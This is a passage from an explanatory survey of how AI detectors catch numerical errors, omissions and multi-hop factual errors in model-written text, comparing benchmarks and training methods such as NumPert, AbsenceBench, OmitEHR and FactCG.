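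The baseline is the share of true claims that the detector passes, while the score after a label-flipping edit is the share of false claims that it flags. The change from the baseline therefore depends heavily on the detector's threshold. A detector that flagged every claim, for example, would show a gain of 100 percentage points.

Combining the two versions of the same edit gives a fairer comparison. For rounded values in *NumPert*:

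| Detector | Change from baseline | False values flagged | True values passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17 | 94% | 75% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | +3 | 89% | 79% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | +9 | 89% | 69% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +13 | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | −17 | 68% | 81% | 75% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B have the same balanced accuracy even though their changes from the baseline differ by 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most false values in this group, but it also rejected 39% of the correctly rounded values and 56% of the ranges that contained the true value. GPT-4o mini had the best score among the proprietary systems on true rounded values, which Aarnes and Setty found surprising for a small model. Its low recall suggests that it just accepted more claims overall.

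GPT-5.4 Pro's balanced accuracy works out to 85% for rounded values, 84% for numbers written as words and 88% for ranges. The model wrongly rejected about a fifth of the true claims in each group, but it also rejected 22% of unaltered true claims, so the edits caused few of these errors. Some of the evidence texts may not clearly show whether the claim is true once the verdict summary is removed.

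Changing the prompt can also move the threshold. *NumPert* added one example of each kind of edit to the instructions, all of them false claims. With reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash then caught 88% of negative-sign edits, up from 59%, but accepted only 63% of unaltered true claims, down from 72%. On rounding, words and ranges, where both versions of the edit exist, its balanced accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points.

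More reasoning did not always help. On average, Qwen3-32B wrote about twice as much reasoning when it got a claim wrong as when it got one right. In one case, the claim's figure was 34,000 veterans, while the highest figure in the evidence was 23,000. The model wrote nearly 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), repeated "23,000" 198 times, and reached the wrong answer. The long reasoning may not have caused these mistakes, because the claims the model got wrong also had longer evidence and may have been harder.

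### Training on altered numbers

In the 2026 study, Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to judge claims. Training the 8-billion-parameter model only on unaltered claims raised its accuracy on unaltered true claims from 86% to 96% but reduced its average recall on label-flipping edits from 63% to 9%. The researchers conclude that this training taught the model to confirm a claim's wording without checking its number against the evidence. The model may also have learned to rely on other signs in the evidence of how fact-checkers had judged the original claim, which stay the same when only the claim changes.

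When half of the training examples had altered numbers, average recall rose to 98%, compared with 74% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Much of that lead comes from two types of edit, masks and negative signs, which the trained model had learned to label as false. On the other four types, the lead is about 7 points. Model size mattered less than training, since even a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 88%.

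To find out which edits the training needed, the researchers left out one kind at a time. Without masked examples, the model caught only 13% of masked claims. Without negative-sign examples, it caught 67% of negative-sign errors. Without examples of numbers written as words, it caught 62% of false numbers written that way, less than before any training. Leaving out rounding, ranges or random replacement hardly reduced recall on the omitted edit, so the researchers call rounding and random replacement redundant.

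However, the model trained without rounded values rejected 46% of the correct ones, apparently because it had not learned that a claim with "about" before a rounded number can still be true. The next table gives balanced accuracy for the three edits that have both versions.

| Detector | Rounding | Words | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 83% | 79% | 84% |
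| Trained on unaltered claims only | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| Trained on all six edits | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Trained without rounding | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Trained without words | 97% | 78% | 96% |
| Trained without ranges | 96% | 94% | 81% |
| Trained without random replacement | 96% | 95% | 95% |

When any one of the three edits in the table was left out of training, the model's balanced accuracy on that edit fell below the untrained model's. Only random replacement was dispensable. A model trained on random replacements alone caught 94% of false ranges but also rejected 82% of true ones, so it had mostly learned to reject ranges. A training set for subtle numerical errors therefore needs harmless edits as well as harmful ones.

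The English training also helped with Spanish claims. Recall on label-flipping edits was 97% for the trained model and 74% for the untrained one. The untrained figure is unreliable because that model gave a usable answer to only 175 of the 717 altered claims.

### Changing the evidence instead of the claim

All these edits change the claim and leave the evidence unchanged. To test the reverse, Aarnes and Setty used VitaminC, a 2021 dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, which pairs a claim with two versions of a sentence, before and after an edit. They kept the real revisions that changed a number, which gave 5,227 pairs in which one version supports the claim and the other contradicts it. A pair counts as correct only if the detector judges both versions correctly.

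| Qwen3-8B | Both versions right | Contradiction missed | Support wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 84% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Trained on altered claims | 54% | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| Trained on VitaminC | 97% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Trained on both | 97% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Training on altered claims made the model much worse at this task. The researchers found a pattern in the pairs that only the trained model got wrong. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". It seems to have checked whether the two figures were roughly equal, which usually works when someone has altered the claim to move it away from the evidence, but fails when the claim sets a limit and the true value falls just short.

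A prompt that explained this mistake raised the share of correct pairs only from 54% to 69%. The trained model gave only a verdict under every prompt, while the untrained model first wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning. Some of the untrained model's advantage may come from that reasoning. The evidence is also much shorter, with a median of 26 words compared with 535 in the first training set.

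The model trained on VitaminC had the opposite weakness. It scored 81% on the QuanTemp claims, compared with 97.5% for the model trained on altered claims. The model trained on both sets scored 98% on each. High recall on altered claims is therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle small discrepancies that arise in other ways.

### How far the number is from the truth

The results in *NumPert* are weak evidence that small numerical errors are harder to catch. All eleven model versions in its main test missed more false numbers written in words than false rounded values. Aarnes and Setty attribute the weaker results on words to how models handle different ways of writing a number. But the errors also differed in size, because the program raised a number by 10% before writing it in words and multiplied it by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 before rounding it. The experiment can't separate the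 effect of wording from that of size.

The models' reasoning suggests that the size of the change played some part in their verdicts. One altered claim gave $330,000 in federal money per COVID-19 case in some states, where the evidence had $300,000. Without examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the discrepancy minor and passed the claim. With the false examples, it rejected the claim because of another 10% difference, $13,200 instead of $12,000 for New York. Whether a 10% difference makes such a claim false is partly a matter of judgement, and the instructions included no rule for deciding this.

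In their 2026 study, Aarnes and Setty directly measured the effect of the size of the change. They grouped the altered claims, excluding masked ones, by the relative distance between the old number and the new one. They could calculate this distance for 3,794 of 4,579 claims. For a range, they measured from the original value to the nearest end.

| Distance from the original value | Claims | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Trained on altered claims |
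|---|---|---|---|
| None (value preserved) | 1,373 | 90.2% | 96.1% |
| Up to 10% | 399 | 88.0% | 95.5% |
| 10–25% | 345 | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| 25–50% | 661 | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| 50–100% | 513 | 94.1% | 98.8% |
| Over 100% | 503 | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The untrained model's error rate falls from 12% for the smallest changes to 3.3% for the largest, excluding the first row, where the number did not really change. This is the most direct evidence here that detectors miss small numerical errors more often, and it probably understates the effect. About 70% of the claims were already false before the edit, so a detector could reject them for the original error, and the size of the change does not measure how far the new number is from the truth.

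A rough calculation gives a sense of how much this might hide. Suppose already-false claims made up 70% of every row and the untrained model judged 95% of them correctly at every distance, which is about its average. Its recall on claims the edit had made false would then be about 72% for changes of up to 10%, 79% for 10–25%, 92% for 25–100%, and close to 100% for larger changes. These figures are only illustrative, because the real mix may vary from row to row.

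In percentage points, training helped most with small changes, with gains of 7.5 and 8.4 in the two smallest groups and 2.9 in the largest. The researchers argue that a model that had only learned to spot traces of editing would have improved equally on changes of all sizes, or most on the conspicuous ones. But the untrained model also made more errors on small changes, so it had more room to improve there. Measured by the share of errors removed, training helped least with the smallest changes, removing about 62% of errors on changes of up to 10% and 80–90% on larger ones.

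A detector built for finance had a similar weakness. In *FinGround*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on labels from GPT-4o to check claims against company filings. Its recall was 90.2% overall but 71.4% when the wrong value was within 5% of the true one. It also rejected some fair approximations, and more than half of its false alarms involved words such as "approximately" and "roughly".

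### When the size of the error matters less

Financial statements are a different kind of test because a detector can check their figures against each other. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) took statements from 43 large US companies and changed one number in each copy, by as little as 0.5%. Detectors had to decide whether the statements were consistent. The table covers 62 planted errors.

| Size of the change | Errors | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 235B | Rule-based program |
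|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 16 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 1–5% | 16 | 100% | 88% | 44% |
| 5–20% | 15 | 100% | 93% | 53% |
| Over 20% | 15 | 100% | 93% | 47% |

None of the three detectors did worse on the smallest changes. The reason is clearest for the rule-based program, which checks 15 relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. It detects a change of any size if the number is part of one of these relationships, and otherwise misses it. A language model that checks sums could behave the same way.

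However, the planted errors also introduced decimals that made them easier to detect. For example, raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave these decimals as its reason for flagging a number. When Panda rounded the changed values to match the rest of the statement, the model's recall fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms on the 43 correct statements. The 79% covers errors of all sizes, so recall may have fallen more for small errors than for large ones.

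Results from many of the other detectors don't show how the size of an error affects detection, because those detectors flagged almost everything. Nine of fourteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rejected 95–100% of the correct statements. The statements listed only some of each company's accounts, and the prompt asked the models to check simplified totals. GPT-4.1, for example, added up Cisco's cash, inventory and unpaid customer bills to $18.2 billion and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. Its arithmetic was right, but the difference came from assets that the statement did not list.

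Error size also made little difference in a test on mathematics. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), AI judges assessed solutions with wrong numbers planted in them. When the error was a plain wrong final answer, the judges' acceptance rate varied by no more than 10 points across four sizes of error. A judge can solve the problem again or compare the answer with the working, and either way an answer off by one is as wrong as an answer off by a thousand. A judge comparing a claim with a news article often has to decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, so small errors are more likely to pass.

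## Missing information

A summary can mislead a reader even though every sentence in it is true. Suppose a doctor writes these notes, invented for this example:

> Mrs Hale, 54, has had a red, swollen patch on her left shin since Monday. She works in a garden centre. The antibiotic clindamycin gave her a severe allergic reaction in 2019. She was prescribed flucloxacillin for seven days. She may take ibuprofen for the pain if her kidney test is normal.

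An AI system summarises them: "Mrs Hale, 54, has had a red, swollen patch on her left shin since Monday. Her doctor prescribed flucloxacillin for seven days."

A claim pipeline would find support for her age, the patch, the date and the prescription, and give the summary a perfect score. But if flucloxacillin fails, another doctor who has read only the summary might prescribe clindamycin. If the summary had said "no drug allergies", a detector could have compared that with the notes and found a contradiction, but because the summary leaves the allergy out, there is no claim about it to check.

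A detector has to start from the notes to find the omission. It lists the facts in them, decides which ones the summary needed, and checks whether the summary includes each of those. The summary also leaves out the garden centre, but that hardly matters. Detecting omissions therefore requires the detector to judge which facts are important, which it doesn't need to do when it only checks whether a source supports a claim.

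Omissions are common in medical summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

### Which omissions count as errors

Studies use "omission" for at least three different problems:

- A missing detail, such as Mrs Hale's allergy. The summary is incomplete but contains no false or unsupported statement, so strictly it contains no hallucination.
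- A missing qualification, as in "She may take ibuprofen for the pain". The notes allow this only if her kidney test is normal. They don't support the unconditional sentence, so it is a factual error that grounded checking can catch.
- An incomplete answer. In MedHallu, the medical test set from 2025, one example asks how penicillin treats strep throat, and the answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria." This is true but doesn't explain how.

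Pandit and colleagues count the penicillin answer as a hallucination. By contrast, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a judge from their own production system that was instructed not to count omissions as errors. They report that in a companion study of notes from three commercial products, *One note in three* (2026), the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% depending on the standard applied.

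This disagreement affects how to read MedHallu's results by category. The judge detected 54% of incomplete answers, 68% of answers that gave a wrong biological mechanism, 68.8% of those that misunderstood the question, and 76.6% of those with fabricated evidence. Pandit and colleagues conclude that incomplete information is harder to detect than fabrication.

The evidence for this is thin because a single Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did all the judging and only 0.5% of the set are fabrications. With about 50 such answers, the 76.6% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Passing "Penicillin kills bacteria" is a mistake only if incomplete answers count as hallucinations, so some of the misses may reflect a different definition of hallucination. The category of misunderstood questions, 76% of the set, may have the same problem, since its example accurately describes vitamin C but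 doesn't say whether it helps patients with sepsis.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) deleted lines from documents, which avoided having to judge what counts as an omission or whether it matters. It gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, then asked which lines were gone. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A simple program that compares two files could solve the task perfectly. The table gives F1 for the lines that each model listed.

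| Model | Average | Code | Poems | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2% | 30.9% | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6% | 40.0% | 72.7% | 96.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 35.7% | 73.5% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 39.4% | 38.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.6% | 28.7% | 25.3% | 37.7% |

When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. However, the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and look out of place in a poem or a block of code, so a model could find them without comparing the two documents. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores probably overstates how much harder omissions are to detect than additions.

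Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to other words in the text, because a deleted line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. To test this, they put a marker in the copy wherever a line was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on code rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. This fits their explanation, but the markers also reveal how many lines are missing and where, which would make the task easier for any reader. Adding such markers to a real summary would require already knowing what it lacks.

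The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that scattered gaps are harder to list than consecutive missing lines, which are more likely when many lines are gone. Part of the effect may come from how F1 is calculated. If a model lists every missing line plus five wrong ones, its F1 is 95% when 50 lines are missing but 67% when five are.

Results for newer models are patchy. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with contracts, code changes and mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 did best in most settings, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 on contracts but mostly didn't help Gemini. The researchers also inserted spaces inside words, as faulty scanning can do. On contracts and mathematics, the three models did worst when a moderate share of the letters had spaces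 between them and partly recovered when all the letters did.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

A summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, so a list of missing lines would be little use. Fox and colleagues tested whether judges notice missing facts that matter. They prepared 112 notes that contained all the main facts from transcripts of medical consultations. They then made faulty copies with one change each, removing a fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202.

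The study's judge was a GPT model with reasoning turned off, tested in eight designs. The designs varied in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it was asked once or eight times. Accuracy was how often the judge rated the faulty note below the complete version, counting ties as half, so chance was 50%. Across the eight designs, accuracy was 79–94% for added or altered facts and 50–63% for missing ones.

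A user has only one version of a note to check. In that setting, the yes/no design that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones. Telling the judge to check for completeness raised both rates, so the instruction mostly lowered its threshold for flagging a note.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a Gemini judge almost always preferred the original to a copy with a crucial omission, which seems to conflict with these results. But that judge saw both texts together, and an omission can make an instruction wrong, as when "delete inactive users" becomes "delete users". When Fox and colleagues repeated two of their designs with a Gemini judge that rated each note separately, it scored 95% and 96% on added or altered facts but only 55% and 68% on missing ones.

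Listing the facts first helped. One method used separate steps to list the facts in the transcript without access to the note, grade their importance, and check each one against the note. It flagged a note if any critical fact was absent, and caught 24.6% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt that told the judge to list and check the facts, with reasoning turned on, caught 36.9% with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. For Mrs Hale, the first method could identify the clindamycin allergy as missing, whereas the single prompt returns only a lower score.

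Both methods still missed most omissions. The first method resembles the way the researchers built the test set, which may favour it. On 261 real notes from the commercial products, false-alarm rates rose to 22.4% for the first method and 44.2% for the single prompt. Some of those alarms may be correct, because the earlier review that cleared the notes could have missed omissions.

### Altering the source: COVERAGE-TRACE

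Two methods from 2026 address separate parts of the problem. COVERAGE-TRACE tests whether a summary includes a particular fact, and OmitEHR determines which facts a summary should include.

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) start from the idea that a summary containing a fact should fit its source less well if that fact changes. One of their examples comes from a meeting about schools:

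1. The user picks a fact in the source, here that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools were doing well.
2. The user makes copies of the source that replace only this fact, with "two thirds", "one half" and "one third".
3. A language model calculates how probable the exact words of the summary are, first given the original source and then given each altered copy.
4. The method averages the drops in probability. A small drop suggests that the summary omits the fact.

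In step 3, the model takes the logarithm of the probability of each token and averages these over the summary, so that long summaries don't look less probable just because they are long. If ℓ is this average, each drop is

drop = ℓ(summary, given the original source) − ℓ(summary, given the altered source).

A summary that repeats "nearly three quarters" should become less probable when the source gives a different figure. The probability of a summary that mentions only "a large share" should change less. In this example, the drop was 0.081 larger for the summary that repeated the figure.

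The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which only one summary in each pair contained the chosen fact. With four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, AUROC was between 0.764 and 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best alternative they tried, an entailment model.

Two control experiments suggest that the method responds to the chosen fact. AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553 when the researchers used alterations intended for other examples, and deleting an unrelated passage also gave results close to chance. But deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it once, so the carefully matched replacements may not be necessary.

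In a third control, Karkehabadi and colleagues reworded the source without changing its meaning, and this also changed the probability of the summary. When they subtracted this effect, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the original signal seems to come from shared wording, which is a serious weakness because good summaries often rephrase their sources.

The method did best on quantities, with an AUROC of 0.888 using one replacement, compared with 0.766 for qualifications and 0.719 for the reasons behind decisions. Each group had only 20 to 24 pairs, so these differences are tentative. In the published examples, the faulty summary keeps a vaguer version of the fact, such as "several years" for "six years". These examples don't show how well the method detects the complete omission of a fact, such as Mrs Hale's allergy. The method could detect that omission only if a user chose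 the allergy as the fact to test.

### Learning what to include: OmitEHR

Lin and colleagues use summaries that clinicians wrote in the past as evidence of what matters. OmitEHR checks AI-written accounts of a patient's hospital stay in five steps:

1. GPT-5 mini compares every sentence in the notes from past admissions with the clinician's summary, and labels whether the summary includes its content directly, indirectly or not at all.
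2. A small model learns to predict from these labels whether a clinician would include a sentence. It uses the wording of the sentence, its place in the record, and the sentences around it.
3. For a new patient, the model ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100.
4. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of these sentences.
5. The system shows clinicians the uncovered sentences, starting with the highest-ranked.

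The researchers trained and tested OmitEHR on 5,000 admissions containing 2.9 million sentences. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 admissions held out from training. For each summary, two clinicians independently reviewed ten possible omissions from OmitEHR and ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5 mini judged the importance of every sentence. The clinicians did not know which system had produced each one.

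| Result for 250 candidates per system | OmitEHR | GPT-5 mini pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician confirmed the omission | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Both clinicians confirmed it | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Confirmed omissions per summary (at least one clinician) | 5.64 | 3.32 |

OmitEHR did better than the pipeline in the table across ten candidates, but only 48% of its top candidates were confirmed by at least one clinician, compared with 52% of the other pipeline's. It cost about $0.13 per summary, roughly half as much as the other pipeline. A stronger model than GPT-5 mini might also judge importance better.

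The study measured how many of the suggested omissions were real, but not how many omissions the system missed. Clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission to find those. The study also did not mix sentences that the summary already covered into the suggestions, so the results don't show how readily the clinicians would confirm a false one.

Judging importance was the main difficulty. Of the OmitEHR candidates that at least one clinician rejected, clinicians considered the fact unimportant in 82% and already covered by the summary in 37%, with some candidates receiving both objections. The clinicians disagreed about 70 of the 250 candidates.

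Past summaries are also an imperfect guide to importance. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. Occasional mistakes should matter little in a large training set, but habits would affect what the model learns. For example, if clinicians usually recorded allergies in another section of the discharge summary, OmitEHR would learn to rank allergies low.

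### How to grade omissions by subtlety

An omission can be hard to notice because the missing fact seems minor, traces of it remain in the text, the source is long, or the text has no visible gap. Researchers have tested each of these causes to some extent.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the fact | Clinical notes, single prompt with reasoning | Caught 59% of critical omissions and 13% of the others |
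| What remains of the fact | Clinical notes, same prompt | Caught 53% when nothing remained, 28% when a fragment remained and 7% when the note stated the fact again elsewhere |
| Length of the text | Deleted lines, three models from 2025 | F1 depended clearly on length for poems, but only weakly for numbers and code |
| Whether the gap shows | Deleted lines with and without markers | Markers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 from 67% to 83% |

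In the first row, the judge missed the less important omissions most often, which is fairly reassuring, but it still missed 41% of the critical ones. The two clinical rows are also somewhat related, since 56% of the critical omissions left no trace in the note, compared with 46% of the others. A test of importance alone would need the same share of omissions without a trace at every level of importance.

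Importance also needs a written definition. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same facts without one, agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of facts.

Omissions are a difficult case when the note still mentions the missing fact elsewhere. The single prompt flagged 7% of the notes in this group, about the same as its false-alarm rate on complete notes. In 55 of 61 such notes, the remaining mention was under a different heading. If Mrs Hale's allergy were missing from her medical history but appeared in the treatment plan, a doctor who read the whole note would still find it. Reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether that is an omission, so missed detections in this group are weak evidence that a detector is poor.

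The results for length come only from tests with deleted lines, where the original and the copy get longer together. To test length in summaries, a researcher could add irrelevant notes to the source while keeping the summary and the missing fact the same. The markers in AbsenceBench are an extreme form of visible gap. A more realistic test would compare a summary with an empty "Allergies" section to one without that section.

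## Claims that take several steps to check

A detector can't check some claims against any single sentence, because the facts it needs are in different places. Suppose an AI-written summary includes this invented claim: "The company that makes the drug tested in the 2021 Arden trial has its headquarters in Denby." To check it, a detector needs three facts from three documents:

1. The trial report: the 2021 Arden trial tested Velotine.
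2. The national drug register: Orrin Labs makes Velotine.
3. The annual report of Orrin Labs: the company has its headquarters in Corvale.

Each fact is one hop, so this is a three-hop claim. It is false because the headquarters are in Corvale. The claim mentions neither Velotine nor Orrin Labs, so the detector can't look up the headquarters until it has worked out both names. If a summary named the drug and the company, the detector would still need the same three facts, but it could check them in any order, and a mistake on one would not affect the others.

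### How mistakes add up

If a claim depends on four steps, and a detector judges each step correctly 90% of the time with independent errors, it judges all four correctly about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Its verdict on the whole claim can be right more often than that, because one false step makes the claim false, so the detector can correctly reject a claim even if it misjudges another step.

Consider a detector that judges each link in a claim independently with 90% accuracy and flags the claim if any link looks wrong. When a four-link claim has one false link, the detector misses the error only if it accepts all four links, which happens about 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9³). It wrongly flags about 34% of true four-link claims (1 − 0.9⁴), because misjudging any one link is enough.

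| Links in the claim | All links judged correctly | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 91% | 19% | 86% |
| 3 | 73% | 92% | 27% | 82% |
| 4 | 66% | 93% | 34% | 79% |

Recall rises slightly as the chain gets longer, but the false-alarm rate more than triples. Long chains would therefore look slightly easier to check if only recall were reported.

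The table assumes that the detector can check each link separately. In the claim about Denby, a mistake at the second step would send the detector to another company's annual report. Its verdict on the headquarters would then be right only by chance, though with two possible verdicts a random guess is right half the time. A detector may also skip the chain and rely on memory or the claim's wording.

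### Accuracy by number of hops

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues published HoVer, an early test of long chains of reasoning. The dataset has about 26,000 claims based on Wikipedia, each labelled as supported or not supported. The claims are grouped by whether they take two, three or four steps ("hops") to check. According to one claim, the 1997 rookie of the year in CART, an American motor-racing series, drives a Ford Fusion in another series. A detector has to identify the driver, Patrick Carpentier, before it can look up his car.

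*Enhancing Multi-Hop Fact Verification with Structured Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares eight systems on HoVer. The paper's own system, LLM-SKAN, uses a Llama 2 model from 2023 to extract relations from the claim and the evidence, and a small network to combine them and give the verdict. The table also includes DeBERTa, a small trained model, and HiSS, which prompts a language model to split the claim and check each part.

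| System | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SKAN | 79.9% | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| DeBERTa | 72.9% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| HiSS | 70.4% | 68.3% | 67.3% |

All eight systems did worse with each added hop, but their accuracy fell by only 1.2 to 3.1 points between two hops and four. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the drop for any one system could be due to chance. The same pattern across all eight is stronger evidence of a real decline, but the systems judged the same claims, so their results are not independent. The training data also had three times as many two-hop claims as four-hop claims, which may account for part of the decline.

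If errors compounded with each link, accuracy would drop more. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, and if supported and unsupported claims are equally common, a system with 80% accuracy at two hops judges each link correctly about 85% of the time. Its accuracy at four hops should then be about 72%, but LLM-SKAN's was 78%. The systems probably don't check the links one by one. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that found such models tend to learn shortcuts for predicting the label.

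An experiment with GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, also suggests that a system can do well on HoVer without following the chain. *Fact in Fragments* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AFEV, a system that splits claims into parts and checks each one. Its accuracy on HoVer was 78.9% with retrieved evidence and worked examples, and 77.2% without either. GPT-3.5 had probably learned many of these Wikipedia facts in training.

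Results on newer models come from a related task, answering multi-hop questions. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested two small commercial models on 100 questions each from HotpotQA, where most questions take two hops, and MuSiQue, where the chains are longer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 90% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and 71% of the MuSiQue questions. GPT-5.4 mini scored 93% and 82%. Both drops are somewhat larger than chance would readily explain, but the two sets differ in more than the number of hops. The drops may also be larger than those on HoVer because a model can rarely guess the answer to an open question.

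A cleaner test of detectors would use invented facts, which no model can remember, and keep the error the same while hiding more of the chain:

- One hop: "Orrin Labs has its headquarters in Denby."
- Two hops: "The company that makes Velotine has its headquarters in Denby."
- Three hops: "The company that makes the drug tested in the 2021 Arden trial has its headquarters in Denby."

Each claim would be paired with a correct version containing "Corvale". If the detector received the same three documents every time and its balanced accuracy still fell, the hidden links would be the most likely cause.

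### How many hops real claims need

Long chains would matter little if AI-written text rarely contained them. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, estimated how common they are by turning each source document into a graph:

1. GPT-4o lists the relations in the document, each connecting two things, such as Orrin Labs and Velotine.
2. It selects the relations that a given claim depends on.
3. The researchers count how many of these connect to each other through shared names. If there are several separate groups, the largest one gives the number of hops.

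They applied this method to sentences from RAGTruth, all written by models from 2023. For comparison, they used the synthetic claims that MiniCheck's developers generated to train it.

| Hops | Business descriptions | News summaries | Answers to questions | MiniCheck's training claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
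| 4 or more | 7.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

About half of the real claims, or slightly more, needed at least two hops to check, compared with 29% of the training claims. MiniCheck was therefore trained on relatively few of the longer chains that it has to check in use.

These hops differ slightly from HoVer's. "Orrin Labs makes Velotine and has its headquarters in Corvale" counts as two hops because both relations involve Orrin Labs, but a detector can check them separately. The method can also miss a step of reasoning. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a source lists a shop as open on Monday and on Tuesday, and the claim is that it opens two days a week. No single relation in the graph matches the claim, so a language model has to make the connection. Lei and colleagues also counted hops only in supported claims, because a hallucinated claim may have no chain in the source. The table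 therefore can't show whether hallucinations tend to occur in long chains.

### Training on longer chains

To give detectors more training on long chains, Lei and colleagues generated new claims. They picked three or four connected relations from a document's graph and had GPT-4o write a claim that combined them. For a matching negative example, they kept the claim and had GPT-4o remove one of the relations from the document. In the Orrin example, the drug register would no longer name the maker of Velotine. Because the claim is worded identically in both examples, a model can't learn to recognise unsupported claims by their style. The label also doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgement of whether the claim is true. The researchers also added claims made from existing multi-hop questions and their answers.

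The FactCG paper trained three small models, each with and without its new data, and tested them on LLM-AggreFact. Leaving out the new data lowered average balanced accuracy by 1.3 to 3.1 points. The best version of the FactCG detector scored 77.2%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o, a frontier model in 2024.

The researchers did not break down the scores by the number of reasoning steps, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from better handling of long chains. One set of news summaries accounts for about 30% of the largest gain. The researchers also ran each experiment only once and tuned FactCG's threshold separately for every dataset.

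A second experiment tested directly whether detectors use all the evidence a claim needs. Lei and colleagues took supported claims that need at least two sentences of evidence and removed one of those sentences from the document. A detector should accept the claim with the full document and reject it with the shortened one. The last column of the table gives the share of claims for which the detector did both. The other two columns are derived from the paper's two measures.

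| Detector (base model) | Passed with the full document | Passed with both documents | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 76% | 62% | 14% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 71% | 47% | 24% |
| FactCG (RoBERTa) | 45% | 21% | 24% |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | 70% | 44% | 27% |
| FactCG (DeBERTa) | 76% | 42% | 34% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 78% | 49% | 29% |
| FactCG (Flan-T5) | 71% | 39% | 32% |

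Even the best detector got both verdicts right for only a third of the claims, passing the claim when its evidence was complete and rejecting it when a sentence was missing. Training on longer chains helped the DeBERTa and Flan-T5 versions by 7 and 3 points. It did not help the RoBERTa version, which passed fewer claims whether or not their evidence was complete. Lei and colleagues also report how often a detector that passed a claim with full evidence rejected it when a sentence was missing. The RoBERTa version of FactCG scored highest on that measure, at 54%, although it got both verdicts right no more often than MiniCheck did.

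Some of these claims may contain two separate facts instead of a chain. In that case, the experiment shows that the detectors overlook missing support, but not that they fail to connect facts.

### Finding the evidence

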